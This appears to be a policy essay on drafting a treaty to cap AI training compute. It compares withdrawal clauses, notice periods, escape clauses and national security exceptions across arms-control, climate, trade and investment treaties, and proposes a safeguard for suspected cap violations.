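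With no end date, companies would also have less reason to stockpile chips for when the cap expires. A failed review would not endanger the treaty, and the technical body could still adjust thresholds between reviews. But the other members would have less leverage than the non-nuclear states had in 1995. They could not vote on amendments or refuse a renewal, so their main remaining threat would be to leave.

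For a limit meant to prevent an irreversible disaster, continuing by default is safer than lapsing, because a new treaty could not undo a superintelligence built after the old one expired. But the limit could then remain in force after it is no longer needed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that had fallen behind in AI could keep its rival under the cap long after most experts thought development was safe, by declining to agree that the requirements had been met.

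## Withdrawal clauses and what happens when a state leaves

If a state is bound by a cap that its rival refuses to lift, it can still try to leave the treaty. Most treaties have a withdrawal clause that lets a party leave without the others' consent. The clause determines how soon the state can leave, how much warning the others get and what obligations it still has to them afterwards.

### The parts of a withdrawal clause

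| Treaty | Earliest exit | Notice | Reasons the state must give | Special terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Any time | 3 months, to all parties and the UN Security Council | "Extraordinary events" that jeopardise its supreme interests | None |
| ABM Treaty | Any time | 6 months, to the other party | The same | None |
| Paris Agreement | 3 years after the agreement took effect | 1 year, to the UN | None | Leaving the UN climate convention also ends membership |
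| Landmine ban | Any time | 6 months, to all parties, the UN and the Security Council | A full explanation | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Energy Charter Treaty | 5 years after joining | 1 year | None | Existing investments keep their protection for 20 years |

Notice periods of six or twelve months are the most common, according to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012). The departing state has to meet all its obligations until the notice period ends, and it remains responsible for earlier breaches after it leaves. A government caught cheating on a compute cap could not escape the legal consequences by withdrawing from the treaty.

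Most withdrawal clauses don't require a state to give reasons, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. The main exception is arms control treaties, where the departing state has to explain its reasons publicly but usually judges for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving.

National law can add another step to withdrawal. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave the International Criminal Court, and the government revoked its notice (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). By contrast, President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress.

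Under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, a state's duties can last long after it leaves. The EU gave notice of withdrawal in June 2024, and the Veblen Institute (2024) lists eight member states that had already done so, including France and Germany. Investments made before a state's exit took effect can remain protected into the 2040s.

### How often states leave

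In Koremenos's random sample of agreements, 70% have a withdrawal clause. She reports in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) that only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. Helfer cites an earlier study of 142 agreements in which more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause, while nearly all the human rights agreements had one. But most of the 142 were between two states, so they are a poor guide to what a large AI treaty would contain.

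Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had lost a member through withdrawal. Older treaties were more likely to have lost one, and 14% of those concluded from 1945 to 1949 had at least one withdrawal.

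Many of these exits were routine. Under some labour and shipping conventions, for example, a state that ratifies a new version automatically leaves the old one. But Helfer did not count threats to leave or notices that states later took back, and both can change how the other parties behave. His figures show that exit is a normal part of treaty practice, but drafters cannot use them to estimate how likely a state is to leave a treaty that holds it back in a race.

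### Arguments for and against a right to leave

Exit clauses draw in cautious states. Helfer argues that they also encourage a dissatisfied state to announce its departure, which exposes it to scrutiny, when it might otherwise cheat in secret. This advantage would matter a great deal for AI, where cheating is hard to detect.

States also use withdrawal to bargain. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after UNESCO had dealt with American complaints. Under a compute cap, the same tactic would give the United States and China far more bargaining power than any other state, because the cap would achieve little if either of them left.

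The case against withdrawal clauses is that members will leave when complying becomes inconvenient, and that others will cooperate less because they expect this. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) supports the second point with a model in which states are unsure about their future domestic politics and the possibility of exit lowers the optimal initial level of cooperation. This result is hard to reconcile with Helfer's claim that flexibility deepens commitments, though exit rights could still bring in more states because each would risk less by joining.

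For a compute cap, which states sign matters more than how many. If the United States and China would both sign without a right to leave, including one would weaken the cap for little benefit. But Washington and Moscow put a withdrawal clause in each of their major nuclear arms treaties, so the United States and China would probably insist on one here too.

A long notice period is a possible compromise. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that it should attract members because each state knows it can leave eventually and that its partners can't leave overnight. Helfer reports Koremenos's finding that notice periods tend to be longer where a treaty has to overcome enforcement problems. Where the problem is commitment, states more often have to wait before they can give notice at all. A compute cap would face both enforcement and commitment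 problems.

Omitting a withdrawal clause from a treaty does not reliably keep states in. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although neither organisation's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. All of them came back within a few years and paid part of the dues they had missed. Helfer suspects from this pattern that prohibiting withdrawal is not the best way to promote cooperation. With an AI treaty, a member could also do irreversible damage during a few years' absence.

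### Who asks for strict exit terms

Investment treaties offer the best evidence on what states want from exit clauses, because there are thousands of them and their terms vary widely. Most are between a country whose companies invest abroad and one that receives the investment. They let foreign investors claim compensation if the host government seizes their property or treats them unfairly.

Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit terms of 2,536 of these treaties and interviewed negotiators. For each treaty they calculated an "effective commitment period", which is how long a state would remain bound if it gave notice the day after ratifying. For example, a treaty with a 10-year initial term that then protects existing investments for another 15 years has a commitment period of 25 years.

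3% of the treaties let a state leave at any time, while 49% allow it at any time after an initial term. Another 35% have a termination window, and a government that misses the window is bound for a further term, which is 20 years under a 2008 treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg Economic Union.

Huikuri and Shim expected the investing country to have more say over the terms. In their account, it wants to tie down the host government, but the same terms would also bind its own future governments, which might want to regulate foreign companies more strictly. They expected this concern to be stronger in democracies, where governments change more often. Democracies would therefore accept long commitments mainly when they distrust the host, which in practice means when it is an autocracy.

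The results of Huikuri and Shim's 2025 study, *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, matched these expectations. When the investing country was a democracy, commitment periods were longer the less democratic the host was, but the host's political system made no detectable difference when the investing country was an autocracy. The pattern held after Huikuri and Shim accounted for the flexibility of the rest of the treaty, changes over time and differences between countries.

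If AI treaties followed the same pattern, the United States would want a long commitment from China and would make one itself in return. But rich countries could largely dictate the terms of investment treaties, and neither the United States nor China could dictate terms to the other. A host country that leaves an investment treaty also puts some companies' money at risk, whereas a state that leaves a compute cap may gain a military advantage. The study is good evidence that distrust makes governments demand strict exit terms, but weaker evidence about whether a rival would agree to them.

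### Departures from arms and climate treaties

North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT in March 1993, after inspectors demanded access to sites they suspected were involved in undeclared plutonium production. It suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and argued that only the one remaining day of notice had to pass. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise this withdrawal. Even so, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

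The Vienna Convention usefully lets a government change its mind by revoking its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. To prevent a state from pausing a notice that has almost expired and resuming it later, an AI treaty could make any pause cancel the notice, so that the state would have to give a new one and wait the full period again. That rule would have removed North Korea's legal argument, but it would not have stopped the weapons programme, which continued despite the sanctions that followed the test.

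The United States followed the ABM Treaty's withdrawal procedure. It gave notice in December 2001, saying it needed defences against terrorists and "rogue" states, and the treaty ended six months later. Within days, the United States began building missile interceptor silos in Alaska. Russia called the decision a mistake but signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads with the United States during the notice period. Russia could safely respond this way because it had far more missiles than the planned defences could stop, but a country that fell behind in AI might have no comparable reserve.

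Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as an example of a treaty of unlimited duration that collapsed once its parties abandoned it. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In February 2019 the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, gave six months' notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its own obligations. It tested a land-based missile with a previously banned range 16 days after the treaty ended. Russia knew from the notice when the treaty would end, but the notice period did little to delay the American programme.

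The Paris Agreement's clause was slower. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the three-year wait and the year's notice kept it in until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. President Biden brought the country back in after only 107 days. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the clause essentially muted the effect of the withdrawal. That is true of American membership but less so of American policy, because the agreement doesn't make states meet their emissions targets, and the Trump administration was free to weaken climate rules at home while it waited.

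The delay also worked only once. The three years ran from the date the agreement took effect, so they had already passed when Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States was out a year later. Drafters could avoid this by restarting the wait whenever a state rejoins. They would also have to prevent a state from avoiding the wait by leaving the parent treaty. A state that leaves the UN climate convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement, and the convention's own waiting period had long since passed by 2017, so Trump could have used that route to get out in about a year. A framework convention on AI with later protocols could have the same gap.

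The landmine ban is the closest parallel to the threat Finke has in mind, because some members left it because of a state that had never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland announced two weeks later that it would leave too, while Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

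These states gave more warning than the treaty's six months, since their parliaments had to approve the decision first. They also left almost together, which fits the earlier model in which one departure makes the next more attractive. Ukraine could not leave because the treaty blocks withdrawals during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, so the ban on wartime withdrawal failed in the kind of emergency it was written for. Several parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

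### Four months or twelve

The two detailed proposals for an AI treaty both let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events require it, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| During the notice period | The cap still applies | The state gives up or disables its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |
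| After leaving | The state may train models above the cap | Other states may still use sanctions, sabotage or force to stop it from developing superintelligence |

Finke recommends a notice period of four months. He derives this from a scenario in which a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts to build a data centre. Members should be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. The notice period would be fairly short compared with other treaties, ranking at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements with notice periods that Koremenos and a co-author analysed.

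Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. He cites the controversies over the NPT and ABM exits and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But any party could end the Washington treaty after its first term, so it is a better precedent for a long first term without an exit than for a treaty that nobody can leave.

Four months is also only an upper limit. A notice period has to be short enough for a member to get out before an outsider overtakes it, and long enough for the other members to respond to the departure. If N is the notice period, then

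r ≤ N ≤ o − t.

Here r is the time the remaining members need to respond, o is the time from when a member notices the outsider's progress until the outsider has a better model, and t is the time the member needs to train its own model once it is free.

If training takes both sides equally long and the member already has a data centre, training time cancels out. The upper limit is then the time the outsider needs to build a data centre, minus any delay in noticing the construction. Finke also gives 12 months as the fastest planned build time for a one-gigawatt data centre.

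| Outsider's building time | Members notice | Longest notice that works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Immediately | 4 months |
| 4 months | After 2 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | Immediately | 12 months |
| 12 months | After 2 months | 10 months |

The lower limit depends on how the cap has affected the other members' data centres. If those members have kept their data centres running for permitted work, they mainly need time to decide whether to leave too, perhaps a few weeks. A clause could let them all leave on the same day as the first state, although that would make it more likely that one departure ends the treaty. If they have dismantled their data centres, they may need four to twelve months to rebuild. In that case r could exceed the upper limit, and no notice period would satisfy both limits.

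Faster progress makes the test harder to meet. Finke acknowledges that building times could fall, which would lower the upper limit. An outsider might also overtake the members by running better algorithms on chips it already has, leaving no construction for satellites to detect. If members learned of this only when the outsider's training run began, even a one-month notice period would be too long.

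Earlier warning would help more than a better choice of notice period. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth, but he notes that large-scale monitoring of computation might change this. If members could see an outsider buying chips a year before it started to build, the upper limit in the first row of the table would rise from 4 months to 16. Without such monitoring, members who set a fixed notice period have to guess how fast others can move. Temporarily suspending the cap would probably suit this emergency better than withdrawal, if the parties could agree to it quickly.

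The upper limit does not apply to the design by Scher and colleagues, because a state that leaves their treaty is still forbidden to train a more powerful model. If an outsider starts to catch up, members are supposed to stop it, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with force. The 12 months in their treaty are instead meant to allow time to remove the departing state's hardware and check that it can no longer build dangerous AI.

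### Leaving without the chips

Scher and colleagues say their terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. A departing state must move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. For South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, leaving could mean giving up much of its largest export industry.

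A state may leave the organisation, but leaving does not give it the right to do what the organisation forbids. A member in good standing can keep its chips, subject to inspection, and continue running existing AI systems. A state that leaves loses the chips and still faces the same countermeasures if it tries to build superintelligence. It would escape the inspections and the duty to cooperate, but it would be worse off in nearly every way that matters to a government competing in AI.

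Supporters of the ban would say they want this because, if a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, no state should be able to gain permission to build one by giving a year's notice. Under a treaty with an ordinary withdrawal clause, every member would have to plan for a rival leaving.

 

A state that wants to leave has little reason to use the clause. A government that has decided to race would do better to keep its chips, refuse the inspectors and dare the others to act. The other states then lose the early warning that a lawful withdrawal would have given them.

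Enforcement is also weakest against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, as an example of a state remaining exposed to countermeasures after leaving. But the United States and China can each veto such sanctions against themselves. Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, drafters would also have to stop a departing member from voting on where its own chips go.

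Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and that the consequences did not stop North Korea from withdrawing. They mention stronger options, including switches that would let each side shut down the other's chips. Without such a measure, their withdrawal terms would bind a small state that the United States and China were both willing to coerce, but either country could itself leave with its data centres intact.

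## Escape clauses, safeguards and national security exceptions

A state under pressure may only need to stop complying with a treaty for a while, or in one field, rather than leave it, and many treaties allow this. A pause does less damage than leaving if the state later resumes compliance, but a government can also use pauses routinely to get around the rule.

### Four ways to be excused

Drafters have four main devices for this. Two of the examples below come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty whose rules the WTO now administers.

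| Device | Example | When it applies | Who judges | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary safeguard | GATT Article XIX | Imports seriously injure domestic producers | The government, subject to challenge at the WTO | Normally up to four years, or eight with an extension |
| Emergency derogation | Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights | War or another emergency threatens the life of the nation | The government, subject to review by the courts | As long as the emergency |
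| National security exception | GATT Article XXI | A state acts to protect its essential security | Disputed | No fixed limit |
| Exclusion from scope | Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act | Always, for purely military systems | Nobody has to approve each use | Permanently |

When a state invokes a safeguard or a derogation, everyone expects it to resume its duties later. There is no such expectation when it invokes a security exception, and an exclusion means the state never had the duty.

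Koremenos found escape clauses, which let states pause their obligations, in 19% of her sample of 234 agreements. Clauses allowing withdrawal were almost four times as common. Helfer describes escape clauses as quite common in trade and human rights treaties, but adds that scholars have not studied well how their use varies across fields. *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos's book on the sample, reports vast variation even within a single field.

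Uncertainty alone does not seem to explain where the clauses appear. Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, classified the same 234 agreements by the problems facing negotiators. They found that negotiators faced high uncertainty about the state of the world in 78% of the economic agreements but only 27% of the human rights agreements.

### Why an escape should cost something

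Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments would agree to an escape clause and also agree to pay for using it. Their model has two countries that trade with each other:

1. The governments settle how much a country must pay, k, each time it uses the escape clause.
2. Each year, domestic companies press their government for protection from imports. The pressure varies unpredictably, and neither government knows how strong it will be in future years, at home or abroad.
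3. Each government sees its own pressure for the year and works out B, what it would gain by raising trade barriers while the other country keeps its barriers low.
4. It then complies, pays k to escape for the year, or breaks the agreement. If it breaks the agreement, cooperation ends for good.

Without an escape clause, cooperation survives only if the largest possible gain from cheating is smaller than the value of all future cooperation:

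largest B < [δ / (1 − δ)] × (P − N).

Here P is the average yearly value of cooperation to a government, N is the yearly value of a trade war, and δ is how much the government values next year relative to this one. Suppose cooperation is worth 2 more per year than a trade war, and δ is 0.9. Future cooperation is then worth 18 more than a trade war. If the government would gain 3 by cheating in an ordinary year but 25 in a rare crisis, it will cooperate until the first crisis and then cheat, which ends the agreement.

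An escape clause costing 10 would save the agreement. In an ordinary year the government complies, because using the clause would gain it only 3. In the crisis it pays 10, protects its industry and returns to compliance the next year. The cost has to be above 3, or the government would use the clause every year, and below a ceiling, K, at which breaking the agreement becomes as attractive as paying. If crises are rare, K is a little under 18.

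The WTO's record fits the prediction that governments use an escape clause more often when they owe less for using it. Governments that restricted imports under Article XIX had to compensate their trading partners. They owed no compensation for imposing anti-dumping duties, which apply to goods that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. Helfer counts 150 uses of Article XIX between 1950 and 1994, while Rosendorff and Milner count more than 2,000 uses of the anti-dumping clause between 1970 and the publication of their article.

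They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. James Fearon had shown that the longer a deal will last, the harder each side bargains over its terms, since it will be bound by them. A government that knows it can get temporary relief has less reason to hold out for better terms.

An AI race would narrow the range of workable costs for invoking the escape clause, because a government that expects the next few years to decide the race cares less about cooperation afterwards. If the discount factor δ falls from 0.9 to 0.75, future cooperation is worth only 6, and a government facing the same crisis would break the agreement rather than accept a cost of 10. The parties would have to set the cost between 3 and about 6. If the ordinary temptation were also above 6, no escape clause could sustain the agreement.

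### Paying for relief or proving the need for it

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the international body only confirms that a government has paid for using an escape clause. Nobody has to check the government's reasons. Governments should want to pay, because payment shows that they intend to return to compliance.

Article XIX developed differently. Helfer reports the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc's finding that governments used the clause more over time, while compensation and retaliation dwindled to a "trivial role". Members instead came to require a government to prove that it met stated conditions, and others could challenge its claim. Pelc's *A Theory of the Design of Flexibility* (2016) argues that the main existing explanation of escape clauses does not fit the domestic reasons countries sign trade agreements.

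The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, combines four protections against abuse:

- Proof of injury: national authorities must investigate and show that increased imports are causing serious injury.
- Time limits: the government must loosen a measure that lasts over a year at regular intervals, and cannot usually restrict the same product again until at least two years after the measure ends.
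- Compensation: the government must offer trading partners something in return, but if imports have risen in absolute terms, they cannot retaliate for the first three years.
- Outside review: any affected member can bring a case at the WTO.

Investigations can filter out many claims. Under the American safeguard law, an independent commission examines whether imports have injured an industry before the president can grant relief. Rosendorff and Milner cite 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, in which 13 industries got protection and seven more got adjustment assistance.

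International review is slower. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on steel. He lifted them in December 2003, after the WTO had ruled against them and the EU had threatened to retaliate. By then American steelmakers had received 21 months of protection that the rules did not allow, and the United States owed no compensation for it. A delay that is tolerable for steel would be long enough to decide an AI race.

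### Who decides what national security requires

GATT Article XXI lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". Governments have long disagreed about whether "which it considers" lets a state decide only whether the action is necessary or also whether an emergency exists.

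American negotiators wrote the security exception in 1947. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a WTO panel's account of the drafting. The American delegate said that an exception for anything related to a member's security interests would "permit anything under the sun". He wanted to cover real security needs without letting countries disguise commercial protection as security.

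No panel ruled on Article XXI, the GATT's national security exception, until 2019. Ukraine had complained about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia answered that it had invoked the exception and that the WTO could only note this. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that the panel could not judge the matter.

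The panel disagreed, but Russia still won. It had to pass three tests:

1. The emergency must exist as a matter of fact. Political or economic quarrels are not enough by themselves. The panel relied partly on a UN General Assembly resolution that treated the situation as an armed conflict.
2. The state must say in good faith which essential interests it is protecting. The less the emergency resembles war, the more specific it has to be.
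3. The action must be a plausible way to protect those interests. If it is, the state alone decides whether the action is necessary.

Both countries welcomed the ruling. Russia kept its restrictions, and Ukraine had established that invoking security does not shield a measure from all scrutiny.

The United States did not pass these tests when it defended the tariffs it imposed in 2018, 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, by arguing that imports were weakening industries its military needed. In December 2022, panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) reports that the panels did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations. They also held that the WTO's safeguard rules did not apply, because the United States had acted under Article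 XXI. A government that calls its tariff a security measure can therefore avoid the time limits and compensation that come with a safeguard, as long as nobody successfully challenges the security claim.

On the day WTO panels ruled against American duties, USTR (2022), the office in charge of American trade policy, announced that the United States would not remove them or "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels". The next month, the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. METI, Japan's trade ministry, notes that the WTO therefore never adopted the panels' reports, which left the cases unresolved.

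In USTR's *Statements by the United States* (2023), the American ambassador objected that under the panels' reasoning a state could act only after irreparable damage, although governments have to anticipate threats. This objection matters more for AI than for steel, because if a rival is secretly training a dangerous model, relations may look normal until it has finished. A treaty that excused the other members from their obligations only after a crisis became visible would do so too late.

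The remedy the United States proposed in March 2026 goes much further than that problem requires. Each member would decide for itself whether an emergency exists, and a panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception (quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, 2026). Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, warns that this would give industrial policy an immunity that most developing countries could not use. WTO ministers met later that month and did not agree on their core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

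The Biden administration made a more promising suggestion in December 2024. It also wanted panels to stop judging security claims, but it proposed that injured countries bring a "non-violation" complaint, in which a country seeks to restore the balance of the bargain without showing that anyone broke a rule. A state could then act on its own judgement but would have to give something up, which is close to Rosendorff and Milner's escape cost. The Trump administration's proposal on security does not mention such complaints.

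### Emergencies and human rights

Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, such as the right to liberty, but never others, such as the right not to be tortured. Lawyers have long worried that governments would use these suspensions, called derogations, as cover for repression. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Christopher Fariss studied derogations and states of emergency around the world between 1976 and 2007.

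According to Helfer's summary of the results, the countries most likely to derogate were stable democracies where courts could check the government and voters could remove it. These governments usually announced which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak or voters had little power, governments had less need for legal permission. Those that derogated anyway generally gave no such details and kept their derogations in place for years. In a separate study, Eric Neumayer found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, including some that the treaties never allow them to suspend. He found no such increase in democracies.

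Domestic courts can restrain a derogation, as they did in Britain. After the attacks of September 2001, the British government derogated from the European Convention to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners. Parliament replaced them with a different system, and the government withdrew the derogation in 2005.

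The parties to an AI treaty could not rely on similar pressure in every member state. On security matters, Chinese courts do not check the leadership, and American courts usually defer to the president. A clause that only required governments to give notice and explain their actions would probably restrain Norway more than China or the United States, the two countries that matter most.

### What AI law leaves out

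The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence and makes an exception for activities that protect national security. National security activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. But the convention has no court to decide whether a party has met these conditions, so in practice each party judges for itself.

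The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system to an army and a police force, it has to meet the Act's requirements for the police use. The Act also applies if a civilian agency later uses a system built for an army.

The Act also has a narrow emergency derogation. Companies normally have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks a high-risk AI system against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. Under Article 46, a national authority can let a specific system into use before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The procedure has most of the protections found in trade safeguards:

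- The authority must conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements.
- The permission lasts only while the assessment is under way.
- The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If one does, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified.
- In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system first and ask for permission during or soon after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system has produced.

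The duty to discard the results is an unusually good idea because a police force that used a system without good reason is supposed to keep nothing it gained. By contrast, a government that has to lift an unlawful tariff keeps the revenue. Authorities have yet to show how they will use Article 46, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

### Did excluding defence keep states in?

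Supporters of the exclusions can argue that governments would otherwise have rejected the rules. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so an AI Act that covered armies would have faced a legal challenge as well as political resistance. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have signed the Council of Europe's convention, but would have been much less likely to do so if it had let outsiders question their military use of AI. The rules still cover many civilian uses, and excluding military AI does not reduce the protection of people who are refused a loan or a job by an algorithm.

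The Council of Europe's AI convention is weak evidence that excluding defence persuades states to join. The Council's statute has excluded national defence from the organisation's remit since 1949, so the drafters had no real choice. They did choose to add the national security exception. Even with the defence exclusion and the national security exception, only the EU has ratified the convention.

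Arms control treaties show that states will accept limits on their armed forces when they want the same limits on their rivals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, regulates military conduct directly. It allows work on protection against chemical weapons, such as gas masks and antidotes, but does not exempt defence as a whole. New START consisted almost entirely of limits on weapons. Governments accepted such treaties with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, but a state that withdraws must at least announce it. A state that relies on an exclusion does not have to notify anyone, so other states cannot count how often exclusions are used.

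The exclusions do more harm where the same model has both civilian and military uses. If a compute cap exempted defence, a government could train a model above the cap in a military data centre and later use it for research, intelligence or the economy. Limiting the exemption to systems used "exclusively" for defence, as the AI Act does, would not help much, because a rival would fear the model's existence and not only its civilian use. Excluding defence was therefore a reasonable concession in exchange for rules on hiring and policing, but it would defeat the purpose of a limit on frontier training.

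### A safeguard for a compute cap

States that agreed to cap training would still need some way to respond if one member cheated or an outsider pulled ahead. Withdrawal under Finke's clause takes four months and is permanent. A safeguard could let a state respond faster without leaving the treaty. Some AI companies' safety policies already include a similar provision, which can excuse the company from a commitment because of a competitor's conduct.

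Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations, and one member suspects that another is training a model with five times as much. A safeguard might have these terms:

| Element | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A named facility is running or preparing a training run above the cap. Losing market share or falling behind in research does not count. |
| Evidence | The claimant identifies the site and the suspected size of the run. It may keep its sources secret. |
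| Reviewer | Three technical experts from countries with no frontier developer order an inspection and decide within 14 days. |
| Duration | The claimant may train one model, no larger than the suspected run, within 90 days. |
| Compensation | The claimant puts a fifth of its monitored AI chips under seal. It gets them back if the experts confirm the claim, and loses the use of them for a year if they reject it. |

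Trade law uses a different form of compensation. Under Article XIX, countries harmed by a safeguard could suspend equivalent concessions of their own. The same rule in an AI treaty would let every other member train a larger model, so one claim could release all 33 parties from Finke's cap. Compensation should burden the claimant without speeding up AI development by other members.

Review has to come before training. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 H100 chips would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times a cap of 10²⁴, in under six days. A government that could train first and justify itself later would have its model before the experts had met. While waiting for review, a government could take steps that are easy to reverse, such as moving chips and preparing data. If the cap were 10²⁶ and the suspected run again five times larger, 100,000 chips would need about 58 days,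 and the experts could stop a run partway through.

A model trained under an exception also remains after the exception ends, unlike a tariff, which ends when the government lifts it. The treaty would therefore have to copy the AI Act's rule on discarding results and require the claimant to delete the model if the claim turned out to be false. Inspectors could not be sure that no copy survived, which is another reason to require review before the exception is used. When Russia suspended New START, the United States lost its right to inspect when it most wanted to do so. The duty to admit inspectors should continue while an exception is in force, just as governments can never suspend the ban on torture.

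None of this would suit the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. If any superintelligence could kill everyone, training a second one in response to the first would add to the danger, and the members should concentrate on stopping the cheater. A safeguard makes more sense under a cap like Finke's, where governments mainly fear falling behind.

### When the evidence is secret

The hardest case is when a government believes its rival is cheating but its evidence comes from an agent or an intercepted message. Publishing the evidence could get the agent killed or let the rival work out which channel to close.

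GATT Article XXI lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Russia used a similar freedom in a 2019 case, describing its emergency as a "hypothetical" situation involving unrest in a neighbouring country and a loss of control over the border, and saying it could not disclose some information. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" only because the conflict with Ukraine was public knowledge. A secret training run leaves no such public record. If the experts demanded proof, an honest government that could not reveal its evidence might have to stay bound while its rival cheated, but any government could escape by claiming to have secret evidence if they took its word.

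The safeguard above avoids part of this problem by treating the intelligence as a tip. The claimant names a building, and inspectors check for themselves what is inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections use the same approach, though no state has ever requested one. If the accused government refuses entry, the experts could treat the refusal as grounds for the safeguard.

| | The rival admits inspectors | The rival refuses |
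|---|---|---|
| The rival is cheating | The experts confirm the claim | The claimant may train, and gets its chips back |
| The rival is complying | The claimant loses the use of its chips for a year | The claimant may train although nobody cheated |

The bottom right-hand cell is a real danger. A government that is complying with the cap may still have military or commercial secrets in its data centres, and may suspect that the accusation is a pretext for spying. Inspectors could check only chip counts, power use and records of training run sizes, but the accused government would have to trust them to do so.

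Sincere governments will also make mistakes. Suppose a rival cheats in one year out of ten, and intelligence agencies detect 80% of the cheating but also raise a false alarm in 10% of honest years. Correct alarms then occur in 8% of all years and false alarms in 9%, so an alarm is right only 47% of the time. If the claimant could train without outside confirmation of its claim, more than half of its escapes would be unjustified even though it never lied. The deposit would discourage weak claims, but a government that expected to lose its chips half the time might also wait too long to report a real violation.

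Naming the site can expose the source, particularly if few people know about the facility. The intelligence might also be too vague to identify a building, or concern a better algorithm that runs on permitted chips, and inspectors could do little with such a claim. The government would then have to reveal more, stay under the cap or give notice of withdrawal. A safeguard that let it exceed the cap anyway would be as self-judging as the exception the United States wants at the WTO.

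## Why firms and investors doubt that AI rules will last

A government can insist on a withdrawal clause or a safeguard before it joins an AI treaty. Companies rarely get such terms, although many AI rules work only if companies spend money years in advance. They have to guess whether the government will keep its commitments, and they have reasons from other industries to doubt that it will.

### Changing the terms after the money is spent

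Suppose a company spends 100 on a solar plant that costs 2 a year to run, because the government has promised to pay 12 a year for its electricity for 20 years. Once the plant is built, the company will keep it running for any payment above 2 a year. The government can therefore cut the payment to 6 and still get the electricity. The company would recover only 80 of its 100 over the 20 years, but it would recover nothing if it closed the plant.

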